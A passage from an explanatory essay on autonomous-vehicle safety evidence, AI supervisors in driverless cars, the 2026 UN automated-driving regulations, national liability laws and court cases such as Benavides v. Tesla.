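Z is close to 0 when a fleet arrives in a new city and approaches 1 as local miles accumulate. The early estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that the new city is like the old ones. That assumption is reasonable for a second sunny city with wide streets but poor for a snowy one, because Waymo's data include almost no driving in snow.

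The assumption can fail badly, as it did on freeways. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that California banned driverless Waymos from freeways after a string of incidents, and that the company suspended freeway driving everywhere. The cars had entered work zones and tried to get around a police roadblock, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had not established how the cars would behave on freeways.

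Other drivers' mistakes also complicate the comparison. Of the 186 Waymo crashes reported in Los Angeles County in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes serious enough to injure somebody or deploy an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Such crashes still belong in the comparison, because a car that brakes for no reason can cause a collision in which the driver behind is legally at fault. In Waymo's data, rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, and they make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. Needless braking may have caused some of them, but Waymo's summary doesn't show how many.

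Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was with human drivers in recent cars with modern safety features, so Waymo's advantage probably does not come mainly from comparing new cars with old ones.

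### How much the supervisor contributes

These figures cannot show whether Waymo's validation layer prevents crashes, because they measure the whole service, including its sensors, maps, choice of routes, driving model and remote assistance. A fleet whose validation layer prevents many crashes could have the same record as one whose layer prevents none.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model's dangerous mistakes per million miles | 0.7 | 7 |
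| Share the supervisor catches | None | 90% |
| Uncaught mistakes per million miles | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Removing the supervisor would do no harm in Fleet A but would make Fleet B ten times more dangerous. A regulator who copied Fleet A's supervisor because of the fleet's good record would gain nothing.

The most direct experiment would be to switch the supervisor off in a randomly chosen half of the cars, but this would expose the public to danger. It would also take a long time to detect a difference in serious crashes, because they are so rare.

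It is safer to replay the supervisor's interventions in simulation. Engineers return the simulation to just before each recorded intervention and run it once with the supervisor and once without. Suppose the supervisor intervened 1,000 times in 10 million miles, and 40 of the replays without it end in a collision. With the supervisor, 3 of those 40 still do, and in 5 cases that had no collision without it, the car is hit from behind. The supervisor has prevented 37 collisions and caused 5, while most of its interventions did not change whether there was a collision. Engineers should then compare severity, because preventing one fatal crash can outweigh causing several minor ones.

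The replay needs closed-loop simulation, which Waymo also uses, so that other road users react to the car. Otherwise, a simulated cyclist would follow the recorded path even if the car no longer braked, although a real cyclist might have swerved. But Waymo's driving model and simulator share a foundation model, so the simulated cyclist may behave as the driving model predicts, which would make the driving model look safer than it is.

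Replaying interventions also leaves out the dangers the supervisor missed. To estimate how many it missed, engineers need to sample ordinary driving and check it independently, for example with human reviewers, for paths the supervisor should have rejected. The sample must include difficult conditions such as low sun.

### Learning from simulated crashes and near misses

Simulation can also test a car against crashes that humans have had. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids common human errors, but much weaker evidence about errors that only software makes, because the original crashes didn't involve any. In Tempe, for example, Uber's software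 lost track of a pedestrian each time it reclassified her.

Near misses on real roads happen often enough for a company to learn from them quickly. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that statistical conclusions take fewer miles when the events are minor, or when the difference to be detected is large. Its 6.1 million miles with trained operators were enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity events, but not in the most severe ones.

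A Waymo in San Diego stopped on light-rail tracks as the barriers came down, according to Mondo. Two passengers got out, and the empty car reversed through a barrier. Nobody was hurt, so the incident would not appear in a table of injury crashes. Another such incident could kill everyone in the car, so engineers should treat this one as seriously as an injury.

Near-miss counts can be misleading if the car has to detect the near misses itself. A car that fails to see a pedestrian and passes 20 cm away may record an uneventful trip. Fewer near misses also don't necessarily mean fewer deaths. An update could reduce hard braking around vehicles the car detects but make it miss more people in dark clothing.

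A company can make such data more useful by connecting each measurement to an assumption in its safety case. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching a crosswalk, where safety engineers want to monitor the probability that it misses a pedestrian. The car cannot measure this while driving, because it has no record of the people it failed to detect. Engineers can use substitutes, such as disagreement between several networks or the weather and time of day. For a supervisor, a useful indicator would be the share of dangerous paths it accepted, as judged later by human reviewers. If the safety case assumes 1% and the reviewers find 5%, the company has to restrict the car or revise the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

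### Whether a better average is enough

Waiting for certainty also leads to deaths. An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or about 100 a day. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reports that the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin analysed Waymo's data and found 91% fewer serious crashes than with human drivers. A doctor who saw such a result for a new treatment would not want to withhold it until researchers understood every side effect. According to Waymo, the research organisation RAND used a model to compare introducing slightly safer cars early with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early introduction could prevent more harm.

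Slotkin's argument depends on the cars being safer than human drivers. If they covered a tenth of US driving and had a death rate 20% below the human rate, they would save about 730 lives a year. If the company were wrong about their safety and the rate were 20% above the human rate, about 730 more people would die each year. The argument is therefore strong for a service with Waymo's record on similar streets, but weak for a new system whose maker only expects it to be safer.

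A larger fleet should also require more evidence. Suppose a company cannot rule out that its cars have ten times the death rate of human drivers. At that rate, the cars would be expected to cause about 0.1 deaths over a million miles and about 110 over a billion, compared with 11 per billion for human drivers. A small trial can therefore be justified with much less evidence than a large fleet, provided the company stops expanding if the results are bad. Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at UC Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that he hoped for "a slow stroll towards safe mobility" instead of a race.

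Opponents of judging by averages object that the people saved and the people killed are different people. If a pedestrian dies because a company left out a cheap camera, pointing to strangers who survived does not answer that pedestrian's complaint. Pedestrians also did not choose the risk or get a ride in return. The objection is convincing when a company knew or should have known of a particular danger and could have removed it at reasonable cost. Cruise, for example, had to correct its pull-over manoeuvre whatever its average crash rate was. The objection would be too strong if it ruled out every system that ever kills somebody, since that would exclude human drivers as well.

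The two arguments conflict most sharply when a company discovers a dangerous fault in a fleet that is safer than human drivers overall. Suppose the fleet has 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, of which the fault causes 0.1. If the company withdraws the cars for a month and average human drivers cover the 17 million miles the fleet would have driven, the expected number of deaths rises from 0.085 to 0.187. Keeping every car in service would save lives on average, but the company would knowingly expose some people to a fault. Often it can avoid the choice by restricting the cars, for example by routing them around railway crossings until it has repaired the software, if the fault appears only there.

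By the same reasoning, a manufacturer whose cars already crash less often than human drivers should still add a supervisor if tests show that it would prevent deaths at a reasonable cost and cause few crashes of its own.

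## Who should answer for oversight among drivers, manufacturers, suppliers and states

A manufacturer that ought to add a supervisor may leave it out unless somebody can discover the omission and hold the company to account. Oversight involves four duties, which different people and organisations can hold: acting when the car makes a mistake, designing the car so that mistakes are rare, checking the design independently, and compensating people who get hurt. If a car with driver assistance hits a pedestrian, the driver may be at fault for not watching and the manufacturer for the software, while an insurer pays for the pedestrian's treatment.

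| Duty | Car with driver assistance | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Act in the moment | Driver | The car's software, with remote staff for slower problems |
| Design safely | Manufacturer and suppliers | Manufacturer and suppliers |
| Check independently | Company reviewers and public authorities | Company reviewers and public authorities |
| Compensate | Usually the driver's insurer, sometimes the manufacturer | Usually the operator or manufacturer, through an insurer |

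The first duty changes most when nobody in the car is driving, because the law then has to make a person or company responsible for what the software does.

### How carmakers and suppliers divide the work

A carmaker may buy its cameras from one company, its chips from another and its driving model from a third. ISO 26262 requires companies that share safety work to sign a development interface agreement. The agreement names a safety manager on each side, lists the tasks each company will perform and specifies the documents they will exchange.

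For the stop-sign detector, the carmaker might supply the hazard analysis and the required detection distance, while the supplier trains and tests the network. The carmaker would then test the detector in the car. The agreement should also cover the years after sale, because if another customer tells the supplier that the detector misses a new sign design, every carmaker using the detector needs to know.

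Suppliers often develop a component before they know which car it will go into. They write down their assumptions about the car, and each carmaker has to check that those assumptions hold. Suppose a supplier designs an emergency braking function for a car that can brake at 8 m/s², but a carmaker fits it to a van that can brake at only 6 m/s². From 30 m/s, the van needs 75 m to stop instead of 56 m. It can hit something 60 m ahead even if both companies did their own work correctly.

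An agreement between a carmaker and its supplier can settle which company does the work and which reimburses the other, but it can't take away the rights of an injured pedestrian who never signed it. The carmaker also can't rely on the agreement to make up for information the supplier withholds. A carmaker that buys a large driving model should therefore insist on access to test results and failure reports, or it will be making safety claims it can't support.

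### How independent a reviewer has to be

ISO 26262 grades the independence of the people who review safety work.

| Grade | Who may carry out the review |
|---|---|
| I0 | Someone other than the author, but the review is only a recommendation |
| I1 | Someone other than the author |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone independent of the department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

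The final functional safety assessment needs grade I2 for ASIL C and I3 for ASIL D, while I0 is enough for ASIL B. The hazard analysis needs an I3 review whatever rating it produces. Otherwise, engineers who wrongly rated a dangerous function as QM would also remove the reviewers who might catch the mistake.

Even I3 doesn't require an outside company. A colleague in another department can do the review if the project's managers don't control that person's budget or decide when the product goes on sale. Internal reviewers know the product and can see confidential data, but both departments answer to the same chief executive, who may want the car on sale this year. An outside assessor is more independent but may depend on the manufacturer for future work. Neither can keep an unsafe car off the road if the company ignores the findings, so a public authority needs the power to do that.

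### What the UN rules of June 2026 require

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. It voted twice because two international agreements with different members govern vehicle rules. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in the first vote and approved the rules unanimously. Thirteen countries, including the US, Canada and China, voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement.

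The two votes have different legal effects. The version under the 1958 agreement, Regulation 185, binds the countries that apply it, and each of them recognises the others' approvals. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the version under the 1998 agreement as a non-binding template that each country can choose to adopt.

Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless taxi with an AI supervisor. It would have to meet five main requirements.

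1. **Safety management.** The company needs a system for managing safety from development until the last taxi leaves service. Auditors inside and outside the company periodically examine it. They might ask who can stop a software release, and whether that person has ever done so.
2. **A safety case.** The company has to show that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk. If its argument relies on the supervisor to reject dangerous paths, it needs evidence of how often the supervisor does so.
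3. **Credible testing.** The company tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also show that the simulator is trustworthy. If the simulated taxi stops in 40 m and the real one needs 46 m, engineers have to correct the simulator or account for the difference.
4. **Monitoring in use.** After launch, the company has to watch how the taxis perform, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities.
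5. **Data recording.** Each taxi must store safety-related data and protect it from tampering. Investigators must be able to retrieve it in a standard format, with information from the manufacturer that explains it.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the fullest account of these requirements, based on the draft the forum later voted on. It notes that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. The taxi must also be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the draft sets no numerical limits and prescribes no technology. A manufacturer could meet the requirements with a learned supervisor, a fixed protection layer or neither, as long as its safety case is sound.

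A UN session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirms that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. One fair objection is that this lets manufacturers decide much of how they are assessed. But a fixed list of tests would have a worse weakness, because a company could train its driving model to pass them. The new approach can work well if the authority employs people who can find flaws in a safety case, but without them it may approve whichever systems have the most impressive documentation.

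Mutual recognition makes this problem more serious. The Straits Times reports that countries under the 1958 agreement will accept each other's approved vehicles without further controls, so one lenient authority could let a poor system onto many countries' roads. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed harmonising audits of safety management, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. Common audits would help, although authorities could still differ in how hard they question a safety case.

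### Why the rules start in January 2027

Reports differ on when the rules will enter into force. In June 2026, UN News (2026) expected this to happen in about a month, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July. But the secretary of the UN working party that drafted the rules told the news agency AFP he expected January 2027.

The official notification from the United Nations (2026) confirms that the regulation is due to enter into force in January 2027. The notification is dated 30 July 2026 and gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation then enters into force unless more than one-fifth of them object. With 62 parties, blocking it would take at least 13 objections, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote.

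Six months from the notification is 30 January 2027, but a UN status report of 17 November, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists 28 January. The dates may differ because, according to the notification, the UN Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July. Either way, the rules were not in force in late July 2026, when ERTICO expected the move from testing to commercial use to speed up.

Countries then have to apply the regulation. In the EU, publication in the Official Journal completes this step, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). European authorities can build on the EU's existing approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

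The non-binding version has no such waiting period, and the forum established it in June. A country that voted for it is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text. If it decides against adoption, it must notify the forum and explain why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not turn the text into federal rules.

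### What the new rules leave open

The UN rules exclude driver assistance, the kind of system in most cars with partial automation. A separate UN regulation covers these systems, and its introduction states that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must monitor permanently. This clearly gives drivers the first duty of oversight, although people are poor at watching automation for long periods.

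Responsibility is harder to assign in Level 3 cars because it has to move from the car to a person while the car is travelling. GlobalAutoRegs summarises several amendments that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in autumn 2026. Under these proposals, the system would keep the car under safe control until the handover is complete, gradually reducing its own steering and braking as the person takes over. If the person isn't ready when time runs out, the car would start a fallback manoeuvre.

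These details decide who is at fault in a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 110 km/h prompts its user to take over within ten seconds, and the user touches the wheel after eight but hasn't looked up. If a touch ended the system's responsibility, the car could hand control to someone who hasn't seen a stopped lorry ahead. The proposals would replace the touch test with a broader one that includes whether the person is in a position to drive and has responded appropriately.

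Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether end-to-end models need their own requirements, partly because investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash or reproduce the model's decision. A data recorder can show that the model didn't brake, but it may not show why.

The group is also discussing whether an authority could approve a driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do with lights and tyres. According to a British paper, authorities would not have to repeat the same assessment for every car model that uses the system, but the requirements would be hard to split, companies might withhold information from each other, and legal responsibility could become unclear. I expect any separate approval to need further tests in each vehicle, because a tyre does much the same job on many cars, while a driving model depends on each car's sensors, brakes and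 steering.

The Commission has proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. This would suit software, because one faulty update can put the same mistake into thousands of cars overnight. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its amendments. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA therefore calls the rules the beginning of a framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

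### Three national answers

Britain, Germany and the US give the same duties to different people.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for the driving to a company. Before a car may drive itself, the government must authorise it, and an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, must answer for how it drives. The person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while the system is in control, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the car issues a valid request to do so. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

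The Act also makes it an offence for companies to give false safety information or withhold it, and it provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer pays the victim of a self-driving car first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Victims therefore don't have to wait for companies to agree on which software module failed.

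Most of this is still in preparation. The government has planned full implementation for the second half of 2027, with smaller pilots of driverless passenger services before then. The Act does not protect British drivers who use driver assistance today.

Germany has had a law for driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since July 2021. It requires a *technical supervisor*, a person who can remotely switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre. For example, if the vehicle can get past a broken-down lorry only by crossing a solid line, it can propose doing so and wait for approval. The supervisor doesn't have to watch every vehicle continuously or react within half a second.

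German law also requires the vehicle to check the technical supervisor's remote advice before following it. If a manoeuvre the supervisor has approved would endanger somebody, the vehicle must not carry it out and must bring itself to a lower-risk state. The registered keeper is liable to people the vehicle injures and must carry insurance that also covers the technical supervisor.

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. Sidley contrasts this with European type approval, in which an authority must test and approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. After US vehicles go on sale, NHTSA can investigate them and seek a recall. States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads; California, for example, suspended Cruise's permits.

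A recall reaches every affected car, and a software update can deliver the repair within days. But NHTSA first has to recognise the defect, and its investigation of Tesla's degradation-detection software had lasted about two years by October 2026. Federal law also requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and such a standard is easier to write for a braking distance than for a safety case. Type approval, by contrast, lets the authority stop a bad car before it reaches the road, but the authority has to judge the car with little evidence from actual use.

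| | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for driverless operation | Authorised company and licensed operator | Keeper, manufacturer and technical supervisor, each with set duties | Varies by state |
| Check before use | Government authorisation | Federal approval of the vehicle and local approval of the area | Manufacturer's own certification, plus any state permit |
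| First source of compensation | Insurer | Keeper's insurer | Varies by state |
| Status | Passed in 2024, full start planned for late 2027 | In force since 2021 | No federal safety rule specific to automated driving as of May 2026 |

American law may still change. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace many state rules with a federal framework. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and remote assistance. It is taking comments until 31 July 2027 and may extend that deadline. A company could ignore the guidance without breaking federal law, but an injured person's lawyers might cite that in court.

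### What EU law adds

The EU AI Act requires human oversight and other safeguards for high-risk AI, but most of these requirements don't apply directly to cars. Article 2 leaves AI safety components in vehicles largely to vehicle-approval law. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new approval rules for such components. A carmaker that uses a learned supervisor therefore goes through one approval system instead of two, and the Act's effect on its cars depends on those rules.

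The new Product Liability Directive is likely to matter sooner to people hurt in a crash. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so most cars already on the road stay under the old rules. As before, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

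The directive makes several changes that suit learned software. It treats software itself as a product, so a software supplier can be liable as well as the carmaker. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply a safety update while the product remains under its control. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

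The new rules on evidence may be the most important change. A court can order a company to disclose relevant records if the claimant has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Without these rules, a right to compensation might be of little use, because a cyclist could hardly work out from the outside why a neural network failed to brake.

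Manufacturers can still challenge the presumption, and in most cases they can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That argument should be harder to make about a known weakness, such as glare in a camera, than about a kind of failure nobody had seen before.

### The crash near Katy

In June 2026 a car crashed into a house near Katy, Texas, and killed someone. According to a Straits Times headline, officials said the victim was a woman and the driver was using Tesla's Autopilot. Prosecutors later charged the driver with manslaughter.

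The manslaughter charge concerns the driver's duty to act in the moment. Texas law defines manslaughter as recklessly causing a death, so to win a conviction the prosecution must prove that the driver consciously disregarded a serious risk. Neither a conviction nor an acquittal would establish whether Tesla designed the system safely, because the charge is about the driver's behaviour. A jury could convict a reckless driver even if the car was defective, or acquit a driver who made an honest mistake even if the car worked as intended.

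To judge the design, investigators need to know whether the system was steering or controlling the speed, what the driver did with the pedals, when the car gave a warning and how long an attentive driver would have had to react. For example, a driver overriding the system with the accelerator ten seconds before the crash would suggest a different conclusion from a sudden swerve one second before it.

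The result for the driver would probably be much the same under Britain's Act, because it protects the user of a car that the government has authorised to drive itself, not the driver of a car with driver assistance. The new UN rules would not have required a safety case for such a car either. The law is clearest about who must watch the road in driver-assistance cars, whose makers face weaker requirements.

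### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and looked for it. The car went through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the parked vehicle. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

McGee accepted that he had been careless but said he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla replied that McGee was solely to blame, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

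In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict and said it would appeal, so the amounts and the division of fault may not be final.

The jury's division of fault fits the facts better than blaming only one side. McGee chose to look away while pressing the accelerator, but a driver reaching for a phone is the kind of misuse a manufacturer can foresee. But one verdict doesn't set a standard for driver assistance. Another jury could divide the fault differently, and engineers can't learn from the verdict what kind of driver monitoring would have been enough.

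These percentages matter to victims in Florida because a defendant there normally pays only its own share of the compensation. The victims would have had to seek the other 67% from McGee, who had settled with them separately. Under the EU's directive, as under the old one, if a defect and a third party's carelessness both contribute to an injury, the manufacturer is liable to the victim for the full compensation and may try to recover part of it from the third party. A pedestrian would therefore not bear the loss if the driver had no money. If the careless driver were the injured person, however, a court could reduce the compensation.

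The case also shows how much can depend on crash data. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it couldn't find important records of the crash, but an expert the lawyers hired recovered them from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding the records deliberately. Most injured people can't pay for such an expert and may not know the records exist.

### What outsiders can learn from crash records

A federal order requires companies to report certain serious crashes to NHTSA if driver assistance or an automated driving system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA publishes much of this information, but companies can ask it to withhold details as confidential business information. These can include the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened.

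Redactions of this kind limit what outsiders can learn about the three fatal Tesla crashes that Hill and Parkinson reported in autumn 2026. The public records aren't enough to determine whether the software caused the deaths.

Even one missing field can hide a dangerous pattern. If the software version is blacked out, for example, outsiders can't tell whether a crashed car was running a bad update or an earlier release.

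Companies have some good reasons for confidentiality. A crash description may identify an injured person, and detailed technical records could help a competitor. NHTSA can also check information that is redacted from the public version. But researchers, journalists and victims have found problems that companies or authorities missed, and they need enough information to do so. The software version, the distance driven with it, the operating conditions and a timeline of warnings and driver inputs would reveal little about how to build a driving model. I think regulators should publish those by default and make companies justify each exception.

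The UN data-recording requirement will help investigators of crashes involving automated driving systems, but it doesn't cover driver assistance or give the public access to the data. Investigators also need the recorder to survive the crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN group plans to consider how well data survives in event data recorders, which are separate devices that store information about a crash, and aims to have a proposal in April 2027.

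### Whether the manufacturer should carry primary responsibility

The best argument for holding the manufacturer primarily responsible is that it can prevent the most harm. It can correct a mistake in every car it has sold, whereas a driver can correct it only in the car they are driving. The manufacturer also chooses the sensors, the training data and the supervisor, and it holds most of the evidence about failures.

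Primary responsibility also gives the company a reason to pay for repairs. In a hypothetical case, a software fault causes ten serious crashes a year, each with losses of $5 million, and a repair would cost $20 million. If the company pays 33% of the losses, it owes $16.5 million in the first year, which is less than the cost of the repair. If it pays all of them, it owes $50 million, and the repair is cheaper. Punitive damages and harm to the company's reputation can change this calculation, but they are much harder to predict.

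Opponents reply that drivers will take less care if somebody else pays. The concern is serious for driver assistance, since some owners reportedly already fool the monitoring camera. But drivers would still risk death, prosecution and the loss of their licences. A court can also treat deliberate sabotage of a safety feature differently from ordinary inattention, which the manufacturer should have expected.

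Another objection is that liability could discourage companies from selling cars that save lives. Suppose the human drivers of 100,000 cars cause 100 serious crashes a year, with losses of $1 million each, and automated cars would halve that number. The manufacturer would become liable for 50 crashes a year instead of almost none, but the losses would fall from $1,000 to $500 per car each year. The company could add the cost to its price, and owners would save more than that on insurance. The objection is stronger for a small company that could go bankrupt after one bad update, or in a legal system where a single jury can award hundreds of millions of dollars.

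Manufacturers also don't control everything. An owner may refuse an update or drive with a dirty camera, a repair shop may mount a sensor at the wrong angle, and a supplier may conceal a fault. These are good reasons to let the manufacturer recover money from whoever caused the problem, but weaker reasons to make an injured pedestrian sort out the dispute first. In Britain, the insurer pays and then pursues the company at fault, which deals with this well and would still protect the pedestrian if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

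The case for holding the manufacturer responsible is therefore strong when a car drives itself, although a taxi operator should answer for what it controls, such as maintenance and remote staff. With driver assistance, a driver who ignores a visible danger for several seconds should share the blame, but the manufacturer alone should answer for a sudden mistake that no attentive driver could have corrected. Courts can draw this distinction only if they have the car's record of the final seconds, so a manufacturer that fails to keep or disclose the record should have to prove that the driver had enough time to react.
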